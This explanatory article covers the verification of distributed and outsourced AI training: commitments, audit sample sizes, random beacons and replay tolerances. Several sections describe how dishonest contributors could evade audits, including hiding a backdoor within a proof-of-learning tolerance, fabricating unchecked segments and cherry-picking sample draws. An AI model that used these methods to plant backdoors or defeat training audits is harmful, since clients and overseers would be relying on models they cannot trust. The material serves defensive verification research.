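# Verifying distributed AI training runs and data contributions through sampling and aggregation

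## What is being checked, and by whom

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of computation, and usually one company does all of it on machines it controls. But small firms and volunteers also pool their computers over the internet to train a shared model, and organisations without suitable hardware pay a provider to train for them. Governments want to know about training runs that they neither own nor host. In each case, one party has to rely on another's work. The *contributor* is the party that supplies the computing work, the trained model or the data, and nobody can assume it is honest. The *verifier* is the party that checks the contributor.

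The obvious check is to repeat all the work, but that takes about as much computation as doing it the first time. Methods that need less computation repeat a random part of the work, combine contributions so that a bad one does little damage, or test several contributions together. What these methods can establish depends on how training works and what exactly the contributor claims to have done.

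### What a contributor hands over

A language model is a long list of numbers, called its parameters. In one *training step*, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a batch of text, and the computer calculates the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions were. The computer then calculates the *gradient*, which is how fast the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. A program called the optimizer uses the gradient to adjust each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An *update* is the change to the parameters that a contributor computes and submits.

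Most optimizers keep running averages of recent gradients, so resuming a run from the middle requires those averages as well as the parameters. A saved copy of both is a *checkpoint*. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a framework for verifying training within scientific projects, also saves the order of the batches and the state of any random alterations to the data. With these records, a verifier can restart the run at the checkpoint and *replay* a short stretch of it.

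A *fine-tune* continues training a finished model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Many fine-tunes leave the original parameters unchanged and train only a small add-on, called an adapter. The best-known kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin tables to a large table of parameters. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers, a typical adapter might consist of two tables of 4,096 by 8, or 65,536 numbers in total, which is 0.4% of the original. Training only an adapter makes the verifier's job easier because everything outside it should exactly match the public starting model.

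When several machines train one model together, they ordinarily average their gradients after every step. Home internet connections cannot carry that traffic. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the time to train a 671-billion-parameter model this way, at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, at 5,000 years. The remedy is to communicate rarely. Each site starts from the same parameters $\theta$, trains alone for $H$ steps on its own share of the data, and ends at its own $\theta_r$. It then submits the difference $\Delta_r = \theta - \theta_r$, which has the name *pseudo-gradient* because it sums up many steps and takes the place of a gradient. The shared model moves by the average over the $R$ sites:

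$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Delta_r$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size, often 1. For example, if a single parameter starts at 1.00 and three sites end at 0.94, 0.97 and 0.91, their pseudo-gradients are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.09. The average is 0.06, so with $\alpha = 1$ the new shared value is 0.94. A single false report, such as −2.91 instead of 0.09 from the third site, would ruin the round by moving the shared value to 1.94.

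*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a 512-million-parameter model. Ordinary training took 2,445 exchanges of about 1 gigabyte each and reached a final loss of 2.69. The paper's own method, SparseLoCo, took 163 exchanges of 17 megabytes each and reached 2.70. Part of the saving in communication comes from compression. A site sends only the largest entries of its pseudo-gradient, coarsely rounded, and keeps the remainder in a local buffer to add to its next submission. Because each submission depends on what the site held back in earlier rounds, a verifier needs the buffer as well as the shared model and the site's data to recompute it.

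### How large the shared runs are

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes what appears to be the largest open run to date by total computation. The model has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 participants took part. In an average round, 24.4 were active and 16.9 had their updates accepted, with a cap of 20 accepted updates. Each round consisted of 30 local steps, which took 20 minutes, and about 70 seconds of communication. A coordinator cannot redo all of this work, because with one machine as powerful as a contributor's, it could recompute only about one submission in 24.

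Anyone could join in principle, but each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. Cruz, whose company Macrocosmos builds a competing system, estimates in *Orion-100B* that this hardware costs about $50 an hour. Lidin and colleagues find the resulting model roughly level with LLaMA-2-70B, an earlier-generation model from Meta, and Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes it as something people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024.

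| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Who took part | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 approved nodes | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | approved participants | 3 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | at least 70, open entry | 5 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 nodes, open entry | 3 × 10²² |
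| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 rented processors | 7 × 10²⁰ |

The last column estimates computation by the usual rule of thumb, six times parameters times tokens, and ranks the runs differently than parameter count does. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used roughly one seven-hundredth of the computation, because Macrocosmos stopped it after about two days due to cost, before opening it to untrusted parties. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, which is also smaller than Covenant-72B but had far more participants: 330 nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days. Each participant held only one slice of the model's layers and passed intermediate results to the next, so a verifier has to consider those results as well as the updates.

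Larger parameter counts have been published, but neither of the following is evidence of a larger completed run. The vendor 0G advertises 107 billion parameters for what it calls a general training framework, and Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with 176 billion parameters on four machines.

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in internet-wide training runs has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold a year for frontier models. When Epoch wrote this in December 2025, the largest internet-wide runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about 1,000 times less than frontier runs. Covenant-72B falls within that range, so its completion is consistent with the estimate. If both trends held, internet-wide runs would catch up in five and a half years.

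Epoch doubts that these trends will hold, because the networks would have to find enough machines. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have delivered about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The roughly $30 billion invested in Bitcoin mining equipment would buy an AI data centre capable of 3 × 10²⁷ in the same time. From such comparisons, Epoch estimates that the networks' runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times today's computation, and concludes that the networks will not reach the frontier this decade. That conclusion would hold even at the top of this very wide range if the frontier, now 1,000 times ahead, keeps growing 5-fold a year, because it would pass the upper figure within about a year.

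### Three checking situations

In a *shared run with a coordinator*, such as Covenant-72B, many contributors send updates to one model, and the coordinator must decide within minutes which to accept. The coordinator knows the current model and the data it assigned to each contributor, but often doesn't know who the contributors are. Covenant-72B used a scoring program that chose updates mainly by testing how much each one lowered the loss on small samples of text.

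An *outsourced run with a client* has one contributor and a contract. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such arrangement in detail. The client publishes a task that fixes the starting checkpoint, the dataset, the training rules, the number of steps, the parameters to train and the numerical tolerance for checks. The provider trains the model and saves evidence at regular points; the stretch between two saved points is an *interval*. A hired committee replays a few randomly chosen intervals, and the provider is paid only if all of them pass. Su and colleagues assume that most committee members are honest. A provider might cheat to save computation or to plant something in the model. Nguyen and colleagues study a related case in which a scientist trains the model and a colleague verifies the training. Scientists rarely know the right procedure in advance, so in this setting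 they explore freely and publish a full specification only for the run they want verified.

A *regulator facing many independent runs* is in a much weaker position. It did not commission the runs, does not hold the data, and may not know that some of the runs exist. Before it can draw a sample, it needs a *sampling frame*, a complete list of the runs, intervals or records to draw from. Laws that impose duties on training above a computation threshold depend on the regulator knowing about those runs. Epoch AI points out that computation is easy to track when it is concentrated in a few very large data centres, and that runs spread across the internet therefore limit which models such laws can reach. By its growth estimates, the models that escape regulation would for now be well behind the frontier.

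### Five claims that need different evidence

"The contributor did the job" bundles together several claims, and a check that settles one of them may leave the others wide open.

Verifiers need to check that a contributor did the claimed work, because a contributor can copy someone else's update or invent records of a training run that never took place. Plausible records are weak evidence that a run happened. Nguyen and colleagues fabricated runs from real gradient statistics, and none of the statistical detectors they tried could distinguish these from honest runs. Recomputing randomly chosen segments did catch the fabricated runs.

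*The work followed the declared procedure.* Su and colleagues list ways to do real work but deliver less than the client paid for: dropping part of each batch, reusing stale gradients, or computing at lower precision. The finished model can look plausible after any of these, so the evidence has to come from the training process itself. The verifier can check that evidence only if the declared procedure is detailed enough to replay.

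*It used the declared data.* Training for the right number of steps on the wrong text, or on text with corrupted labels, takes as much computing as training on the declared data. A verifier who replays an interval of training needs the actual batches. A coordinator can accept weaker evidence by testing whether an update improves the model more on the assigned data than on other data, as Covenant's coordinator did.

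The easiest claim to test is that a contribution improved the model, since the verifier only has to run the model before and after on text of its own choosing. Some projects check nothing else. In the competition behind dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I*, a 10-billion-parameter model, entrants repeatedly trained challengers to the current best checkpoint, and a challenger replaced it only after a statistically robust fall in loss. Challengers won 203 of 2,163 contests between June and August 2026. This test doesn't show how a winner was trained or on what data. It can also be unfair to honest work, because a properly computed update from an unlucky batch may help very little.

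*Nothing undeclared was added.* The standard worry is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger. Su and colleagues built an attack that changed selected predictions while leaving the overall benchmark score almost unchanged, so the altered model would have passed the improvement test. This claim is the hardest of the five to check because it concerns everything that happened in the run, and a sampled replay covers only the intervals drawn. Even within those intervals, Su and colleagues promise to detect only deviations that visibly change the gradients.

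A coordinator can often accept updates that weren't produced by the specified procedure, as long as they improve the model and contain nothing harmful. A client has paid for all five. A regulator may not care whether the model improved.

### Fixing the records before the check

Random checks fail if the contributor can alter its records after learning which ones the verifier will check. The usual protection is a *commitment*, a short cryptographic fingerprint that the contributor publishes before the records are chosen. A hash function turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of, say, 32 bytes. Changing a single bit of the file gives an entirely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same fingerprint. Suppose a run has eight checkpoints. The contributor hashes each one to get $h_1$ to $h_8$, hashes these in pairs to get $h_{12}$, $h_{34}$,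 $h_{56}$ and $h_{78}$, hashes those in pairs to get $h_{1234}$ and $h_{5678}$, and hashes these two into one root, which it publishes. A random draw then picks checkpoint 5. The contributor hands over that checkpoint together with $h_6$, $h_{78}$ and $h_{1234}$. The verifier hashes the checkpoint and combines the result with $h_6$, then with $h_{78}$, then with $h_{1234}$. If the final hash matches the published root, this is the file the contributor committed to. Checking one checkpoint this way takes three extra fingerprints in a run with eight checkpoints, and twenty in a run with a million.

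This structure is a hash tree, or Merkle tree. The trainer must commit to it before learning which checkpoints will be drawn for replay, so Nguyen and colleagues take the randomness for the draw from something that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the next block of a public blockchain. They also publish one root for each pass through the data, which lets the trainer delete every checkpoint that the draw did not select and reduces storage 5- to 17-fold. A contributor can still commit to a fabricated checkpoint as easily as to a real one, and only the replay exposes it.

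### Two ways for a check to go wrong

Replay is complicated because honest recomputation does not always give identical numbers. Computers round after each operation and different processors add in different orders, so the results differ slightly. Two honest runs with different random starts end with entirely different parameters. A verifier must therefore allow some tolerance, which makes two kinds of error possible. *False rejection* means failing honest work, and *false acceptance* means passing work that broke the rules. (Papers in this field often write "false positive" for the former and "false negative" for the latter.) Nguyen and colleagues note that a stricter check catches more cheats but also fails more honest contributors. In tests on very small models, their system wrongly rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs.

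Small rates add up when a contributor has to pass every check. Su and colleagues give the formula. If a run has $K$ intervals, of which $R$ would fail despite being honest, and the committee draws $q$ of them at random, the chance of rejecting the honest provider is

$$1-\binom{K-R}{q}\bigg/\binom{K}{q}$$

If 5 of an honest provider's 1,000 intervals would fail the check by bad luck, a random sample of 20 has about a 9.6% chance of including at least one of them. An error rate of 0.5% per interval would therefore cost nearly one in ten honest providers their payment.

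A verifier may accept bad work because it never checks the work, or because it checks and finds the result within tolerance. *TAO* (2025), a scheme for checking neural-network computations, treats these cases separately. If the verifier checks 5% of all claims and one in a thousand of the frauds it checks falls within tolerance, the overall chance of detecting a fraud is 4.995%, and nearly all the frauds that escape are ones it never checked.

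## How many runs or records must be sampled

The number of items a verifier must check depends mainly on how many items are on the list and how many of them are bad. The same arithmetic applies whether the items are whole training runs, intervals within one run or records in a dataset. We first assume that every check correctly identifies an item as good or bad.

### The chance of finding at least one bad item

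Suppose a list has $N$ items, $d$ of them bad, and the verifier draws $q$ different items at random. There are $\binom{N}{q}$ possible samples, all equally likely, and $\binom{N-d}{q}$ of them contain only good items. The detection probability is therefore

$$P = 1-\binom{N-d}{q}\bigg/\binom{N}{q}$$

For example, a verifier might draw three items at random from a set of ten that contains two bad ones. The first draw misses the bad items with probability 8/10. If it does, the second misses with probability 7/9, and if that misses too, the third misses with probability 6/8. All three miss 47% of the time, so the verifier finds at least one bad item 53% of the time.

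If the list is long and the sample is small, taking out a few items hardly changes the mix. Each draw then misses with a probability of about $1-f$, where $f = d/N$ is the bad share, and

$$P \approx 1-(1-f)^q$$

The approximation slightly overstates the chance of missing everything, because it ignores the small advantage of drawing without replacement. To keep that chance down to $\beta$, the verifier needs $q = \ln\beta/\ln(1-f)$ checks, or roughly $3/f$ for 95% detection ($\beta = 0.05$).

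Shorter lists need a more exact rule. Instead of asking whether the $q$ draws avoid the bad items, ask whether each bad item stays out of the sample. The first stays out with probability $1-q/N$, the next with probability $1-q/(N-1)$, and so on for $d$ factors. Replacing all the denominators by their average, $N-(d-1)/2$, and solving for $q$ gives

$$q \approx \left(1-\beta^{1/d}\right)\left(N-\frac{d-1}{2}\right)$$

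If 1% of the items are bad and the verifier wants a 95% chance of detecting at least one, the rule gives 258 checks for a list of 1,000 items and 298 for a list of 100,000, only 40 more for a list a hundred times longer. *Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (2009) uses a different approach, which also explains why the shorter list needs fewer checks. If the verifier put each item back after drawing it, it would need about 298 draws for either list, but on the list of 1,000 those draws would include only about 258 different items.

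Auditing a long list therefore takes few samples when a fixed *share* of the items is bad, but many when the *number* of bad items is small, as the following figures for a list of 10,000 show.

| Bad items among 10,000 | Checks for 95% detection | Detection with 500 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 5% |
| 2 | 7,764 | 10% |
| 10 | 2,588 | 40% |
| 100 | 294 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 29 | almost 100% |

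A verifier who samples $q$ of $N$ items has a probability of $q/N$ of finding a single bad one, so it must check 95% of the list to have a 95% chance of finding it. *vVote* (2014), which describes a verifiable voting system, gives an approximation for lists with more bad items: a verifier who checks a share $r$ of the items misses all $d$ bad ones with a probability of about $(1-r)^d$. Checking 0.5% of the ballots and finding no errors is therefore enough for 99% confidence that fewer than 1,000 are wrong, however many ballots there are.

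The number of samples needed depends on the kind of cheating, because different kinds leave different numbers of bad items. A provider who wants to save computation has to skip a lot of work to make it worthwhile, and sampling catches that easily. Someone planting a backdoor may need to tamper with only one or two intervals, which sampling can easily miss. Rare poisoned records in a dataset are hard to catch for the same reason.

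Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula by replaying ten segments from each of several hundred partly fabricated runs. With 10% of a run fabricated, the formula predicts that at most 35% of runs pass, and between 31% and 49% did, depending on the type of model. With 30% fabricated, it predicts at most 3%, and 2 to 4% passed. No runs passed with half fabricated. In the worst group, 22 of 45 runs passed. In 21 of those, all ten sampled segments were honest. That should happen in about 30% of runs but happened in 47%, so the high pass rate was mostly bad luck. The other run passed because the one suspect segment in its sample was only partly fabricated and fell within the tolerance. Detecting 95% of runs that are 10% fabricated takes 29 segments. But a single tampered segment would have appeared in only 1.5 to 12% of these ten-segment samples.

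### Opening more runs or replaying more intervals

To audit many runs, the verifier first picks which runs to open and then picks intervals to replay in each. Opening a run takes work beyond the replay itself, because the verifier must obtain the records, check them against the commitment and set up the replay software.

Take 10,000 fine-tunes, 100 of them falsified, with 5% of the intervals false in each falsified run. If the verifier replays 20 intervals in a falsified run, it finds a false one with probability $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Since 1% of runs are falsified, each run it opens has a 0.64% chance of exposing a fraud. Reaching 95% detection takes about 466 opened runs and 9,320 replayed intervals. If the verifier instead replays one interval per run, each opened run has only a 0.05% chance of exposing a fraud. It then needs about 5,990 runs, but also only 5,990 intervals. In general,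 with a share $F$ of runs falsified, a share $g$ of intervals false within them, $n$ runs opened and $m$ intervals replayed in each,

$$P \approx 1-\left[1-F\left(1-(1-g)^m\right)\right]^n$$

Spreading the replays over more runs saves computation, because one false interval exposes a run and any others found in it add nothing, but replaying more intervals per run reduces the number of runs that must be opened. In this example, the 20-interval plan takes less work overall whenever opening a run takes more than about 0.6 times as much work as replaying an interval. If opening a run takes as much work as ten replays, the best choice is about 17 intervals per run, though the total work hardly changes between 15 and 20. At least about 300 runs must be opened however many intervals are replayed, because the sample must contain a falsified run.

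Veterinary investigators face the same choice between visiting more herds and testing more animals in each. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains that they usually sample herds first to save travel, and that they lose some precision because animals in one herd resemble each other. The standard correction multiplies the sample size for independent draws by a *design effect* $D = 1+(b-1)\rho$, where $b$ is the number of animals sampled per herd and $\rho$ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). In the fine-tune example, $\rho$ is about 0.05, so $D$ is 1.94 for 20 intervals per run. The correction would require about 11,600 intervals, whereas the direct calculation gives 9,320. The correction is a cautious shortcut for verifiers who know roughly how alike the intervals in a run are but not how cheating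 is distributed.

The length of the intervals also affects how long an audit takes. Su and colleagues modelled the audit of a million-step run in which a five-member committee replays 5% of the intervals. The committee needs 337 hours to check 50,000 one-step intervals but 4.6 hours to check 25 intervals of 2,000 steps, even though it replays about the same number of steps. Most of the extra time is spent loading checkpoints and checking fingerprints.

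These two audits give different protection. Suppose the provider falsifies 2,000 consecutive steps that make up one long interval. The long-interval audit has a 5% chance of checking that interval, while the one-step audit would almost certainly check some of the false steps. If the provider instead spreads the 2,000 false steps evenly over the run, every long interval contains about four of them, so checking any interval will reveal the cheating as long as four false steps in 2,000 produce a visible difference. Readers therefore can't infer much about detection from the audit fraction unless they also know the interval length and the likely pattern of cheating.

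### When the check itself makes mistakes

A check may pass a bad item. If it recognises bad items with probability $s$, a single draw exposes one with probability $f \cdot s$, and the detection probability becomes

$$P \approx 1-(1-f\cdot s)^q$$

With 1% bad items and a check that catches 80% of them, 95% detection takes 373 checks instead of 299.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies a formula of this form to processors. It proposes that AI chips save fingerprints of their memory at random moments, about once every ten days, and that inspectors examine a random sample of chips for traces of a large undeclared run. After 30 days, about 95% of the chips involved would hold a trace, so $s$ is 0.95. Suppose a firm owns 100,000 chips and uses about 120 of them to complete a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, within a month. Inspectors would have to examine about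 2,000 chips a month for a 90% chance of finding a trace of it. A run 400 times larger would occupy about half the chips, and around five inspections a month would be enough. If the small run could be anywhere among 10 million chips, the paper estimates that inspectors would need 2.4 million inspections a year.

The opposite mistake, failing a good item, causes more trouble when bad items are rare. Suppose the verifier makes 300 checks, 1% of the items are bad, and the check wrongly rejects 1% of good ones. The verifier can expect to find 3 bad items and reject about 3 good ones (297 × 0.01). Half of its alarms are false, even though the check is right 99% of the time. If only 0.1% of items are bad, there are ten false alarms for every true one.

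A false rejection rate of 1% is realistic for replayed training. Su and colleagues measured rates of up to 0.433% per interval in honest runs, or about one false alarm in 300 checks. When they calibrated the tolerance on one dataset and used it on another, the rate reached 1.1%, or about three in 300.

A verifier therefore can't reject a whole population over a single failed item. With a 1% false rejection rate, 300 checks of entirely honest items produce at least one failure 95% of the time. The verifier can instead allow a certain number of failures, and Stevenson describes a method by Cameron and Baldock that calculates this cut-off from both error rates. But this requires many more checks. To distinguish a population with 1% bad items from an entirely honest one, with less than a 5% chance of either mistake, the verifier needs about 1,700 checks and would allow up to 24 failures.

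Rechecking only the items that failed takes much less work. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, explain that animal health authorities investigate every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out, which lets them treat the whole procedure as free of false alarms. In the example above, that would mean about six closer checks on top of the 300. However, the second check must be able to give a different result. If an honestly computed interval failed because the verifier's processor rounds differently from the contributor's, replaying it on the verifier's processor will fail it again.

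### What a clean sample shows

If every check passes, the verifier can set an upper bound on the share of bad items, though it can't conclude that there are none. It finds the bound by solving the detection formula for the bad share that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time. After $q$ clean checks this is about $3/q$, so 300 clean checks give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of items are bad. For 99% confidence, the bound is about $4.6/q$. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) calculates such bounds for paper ballots. If officials inspect 1,000 ballots and find no errors, they can be 99% confident that the error rate is below 0.46%. With 500 clean ballots the bound is 0.92%, and a single error among the 1,000 raises the bound from 0.46% to 0.66%.

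An error rate below 0.46% can still be too high if one tampered interval is enough to plant a backdoor. Animal health programmes choose a *design prevalence* in advance, which is the lowest level of infection that the programme is designed to detect. Meletis and colleagues note that absolute proof of freedom from infection would require testing every animal with a perfect test. A verifier of training runs would similarly have to state beforehand how much cheating it is trying to rule out, because the same clean sample can be strong evidence against a high rate of cheating and almost no evidence against a lower one.

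It is also easy to misread "95% confidence" as a 95% chance that the contributor is honest. That chance depends on how likely cheating was before the audit. If $\pi$ is the prior probability that cheating is present at the design level, and no false alarms remain, then after a clean sample

$$\Pr(\text{no such cheating}) = \frac{1-\pi}{(1-\pi)+\pi(1-P)}$$

If the prior probability of cheating is 10% and the sample has a 95% chance of detecting it, a clean sample raises the probability of honesty from 90% to 99.4%. If the verifier had good reason to think cheating was 90% likely, the same result raises the probability of honesty from 10% to only 69%. Meletis and colleagues use the equivalent probability for disease, the probability of freedom from infection, and carry it forward from one period to the next, allowing for the chance that infection has entered in the meantime. A verifier that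 audits the same contributor every month could update its estimate in the same way.

### Sampling by risk

It makes sense to check more of the items that are more likely to be bad. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 fine-tunes come from contributors with no track record, and that this group includes 50 of the 100 falsified runs. If each check tests a whole run perfectly, a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified run takes 57 checks within this group, compared with 294 in a uniform sample of all the fine-tunes.

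This works as long as the verifier is right about the risk and contributors can't exploit it. Unlike cattle, contributors can deliberately move into a lower-risk group by acquiring a track record or submitting work through someone who has one. If all the cheating moves out of the high-risk group, the 57 checks will find none of it. A clean result also gives no upper bound on how many of the other 9,000 runs are bad.

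Election auditors combine uniform and risk-based sampling. *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008) recommends a base rate of sampling everywhere, such as the 1% that California law requires, and larger samples in contests that are close or where the first sample turns up errors. For the fine-tunes, the verifier could check the 57 runs in the high-risk group plus 100 chosen at random from the other 9,000. Even if every cheat moved out of the high-risk group, the verifier would have a 67% chance of finding at least one, with a total sample about half the size of the uniform one. Risk-based sampling is the better choice when the signs of risk are informative and hard to fake. If contributors can easily change how risky they look, uniform sampling is safer, because looking less risky doesn't lower their chance of being checked.

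### Making the draw unpredictable

All the formulas above assume that the list is complete, that contributors committed to their records before the draw, and that nobody could predict or influence the draw. A run missing from the list cannot be selected, however large the sample.

Even with random selection, the trainer can sometimes work out which segments will not be checked. Nguyen and colleagues fix the number of segments to check and reveal the selected ones after each pass through the data. Once all of them have been revealed, the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run and can safely fabricate it. They acknowledge that their detection formula fails in this case and suggest deciding on each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the trainer cannot use past selections to predict later ones. The total number of checks then varies from run to run.

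A contributor that draws its own sample can pick the items that look best, but outsiders have to trust the verifier if it draws the sample instead. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) present a protocol that avoids both problems, NoCherry, in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*. They designed it for private test sets, but it suits any list of private records, including training data.

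The data holder first computes a fingerprint of every item, mixed with a secret random number so that nobody can guess an item and check the guess against its fingerprint. It signs the list of fingerprints and sends it to several independent servers. The sample depends on a public *randomness beacon* called drand, a network that no single operator controls and that publishes a new random value every three seconds. The signed list includes the beacon's current round number, and the value published two rounds later selects the items. Each server accepts the list only if it arrives more than a second before that value is due, and returns a signed receipt. The holder then reveals the selected items, and anyone with the receipts can recompute the selection. If the holder doesn't reveal a selected item, the verifier counts it as failed.

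This takes little computation. On a laptop, committing to 100,000 items took 0.2 seconds, plus the time to read and hash the files, about 25 seconds for 10 gibibytes. Checking a receipt took between 0.12 and 0.24 seconds, and checking the reveal of 10,000 selected items took less than half a second. The list takes up 67 bytes per item, or 6.7 megabytes for 100,000 items.

Timing caused more trouble. Karamuk and colleagues first let each of three servers use the next beacon value after the list arrived. When the arrivals were a second apart, the servers used different values in about a third of the trials, which nearly always produced different samples. Once the signed list named the round, the servers agreed on the round for all 807 submissions that they accepted, but they also rejected many lists for arriving too late. If the holder's software asked a public relay for the latest round, the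 servers accepted only 70% of immediate submissions, because the relay often lagged behind the beacon. Using the computer's own clock as well raised this to 97%. Even then, at least one server rejected the list in 14 of 140 trials. In all 14, the researchers had deliberately spread the arrivals over 2.5 to 3 seconds.

A more serious weakness is that a dishonest holder can draw more than once. It can shuffle the same data into several different lists, register them all and publish only the receipt with the most favourable sample. If one draw detects cheating with probability $P$, then $g$ hidden draws reduce the probability of detection to $P^g$. With ten bad items among 1,000 and a 10% sample, the holder escapes detection 35% of the time with one draw and 88% of the time if it can choose the best of five.

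To block a second draw, NoCherry has the verifier fix a name for the audit and a set of required servers in advance. An honest server registers only one list under each name, so one honest server among those required is enough. The holder might still see an unfavourable sample, claim that a server had failed and ask to start again under a new name. To prevent this, the verifier asks the servers directly which list they registered, and any registered list without a complete set of receipts and revealed items counts as a failed audit. An honest holder can therefore fail because its list reached a single server a second too late and was rejected. Choosing a later beacon round would make such failures rarer but lengthen the wait.

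The protection disappears if the verifier accepts audits under any name or from any new identity. The protocol also does not establish that the list was complete before the holder signed it. The experiments ran on a local testbed, so they did not measure how often honest holders would fail with servers spread across the internet.

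## Replaying parts of a training run

Once the draw has selected an interval, the verifier recomputes it and decides whether the result matches the contributor's. This is difficult because two machines rarely produce exactly the same numbers, even when the contributor is honest. Some designs accept a limited difference between the results, others make all machines calculate identically, and one runs the replay on the contributor's own machine.

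### An audit from start to finish

In OVIG, the system Su and colleagues built for outsourced fine-tuning, the client first publishes a task, as is usual, that fixes everything affecting the calculation, including the batch order, random seeds and step sizes. This leaves the provider no choices to make, and anyone can work out before training starts which batch belongs to step 40,000.

After training, the provider commits to the finished model and to the checkpoint at the end of each interval. Only after this commitment does a public random value select the intervals to audit. For each selected interval, the provider hands over the checkpoints at the start and the end. Each committee member checks both against the commitment, loads the first, runs the declared steps and compares the result with the second.

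The checkpoints form a chain. Each interval starts from the checkpoint that ended the previous one, the first checkpoint must match the published starting model, and the last must match the delivered model. Without these rules, a provider could train one model honestly, deliver another and pass every replay. If the provider swaps in a different model at the end, the last checkpoint will be one that honest training would not have reached, so a replay of the last interval will fail. The provider can make the swap in a different interval, but then a replay of that interval will fail. However, the provider needs only one such interval, and a small sample will usually miss it.

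### Why honest machines disagree

Because computers round after every addition, the order in which numbers are added can change the result. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic. Adding the first two numbers first gives a total about 0.000002 higher than adding the first and third first. This difference is enough to make the totals round in opposite directions when converted to 16-bit format, the first to 23.390625 and the second to 23.375.

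Graphics processors (GPUs) split each large sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU split it differently because they have different numbers of cores and amounts of fast memory. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same networks on three types of Nvidia GPU, with the same software, data order and random seed. Repeated runs on one type gave identical models. Runs on different types gave models that drifted further apart as training went on, even with the software's settings for reproducible results switched on.

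This is why the verifier restarts from the contributor's checkpoint in every audited interval. Differences between their results can then build up over only one interval. They still don't disappear, so the verifier has to accept results that are close but not identical.

### How a tolerance lets tampering through

A contributor that knows how much disagreement the verifier accepts can try to hide its tampering within that margin. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed *proof-of-learning*, in which the trainer logs its batches and checkpoints. A verifier then replays selected steps and accepts the run if the resulting parameters are close enough to the claimed ones. Several later papers showed that trainers could spoof these proofs.

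Su and colleagues measured how much room such a margin leaves. They simulated a provider that wants to change 100 specific predictions, all of which the model gets right by a narrow margin. At each step the provider calculates the honest gradient $G_{\text{normal}}$ and a second gradient $G_{\text{target}}$ that pushes the model towards the wrong answers. It then trains on

$$G = G_{\text{normal}} + \lambda\, G_{\text{target}}$$

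and makes $\lambda$ as large as it can without failing the check. Without any check, the attack changed between 86 and 100% of the targeted predictions, depending on the model. The following table shows how often it succeeded against a check in the style of proof-of-learning, which measures the overall distance between the replayed parameters and the claimed ones.

| Model | 1-step intervals | 10 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps | 2,000 steps |
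|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (language) | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B (language) | 0% | 5% | 13% | 31% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 (images) | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Longer intervals reduce the resources an audit needs, but they also give the results of honest machines more time to diverge. The verifier must then widen its tolerance to avoid failing honest work, which gives an attacker equal extra room to deviate. OVIG's own check reduced the attack success rate to zero for all three models at every interval length tested, including 2,000 steps.

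### A tolerance on gradients

OVIG compares gradients instead of parameters. After the replay, a committee member has two versions of the model at the end of the interval, its own and the provider's. It calculates the gradient of each on the same batch and takes the difference for each parameter. It then sorts the differences by size and finds the 1st percentile, the 2nd percentile, the median and so on up to the maximum. Each percentile has its own limits, and the interval passes only if all the percentiles are within them, both in absolute terms and relative to the size of the gradient.

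Su and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. First, a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few parameters, whereas the percentiles show how the differences are distributed. Second, two parameter changes of the same size can affect the model very differently. The gradient changes more when the parameters move in a direction in which the loss curves sharply.

To set the limits, someone has to run a short stretch of honest training and replay it on different hardware. Su and colleagues used ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They recorded the largest difference for each parameter and turned these differences into percentiles. For audits, they multiplied the resulting limits by three. Whoever sets the limits must be honest, because limits that are too loose would let tampering pass. OVIG therefore has the committee verify the calibration before training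 starts.

#### Honest work that fails

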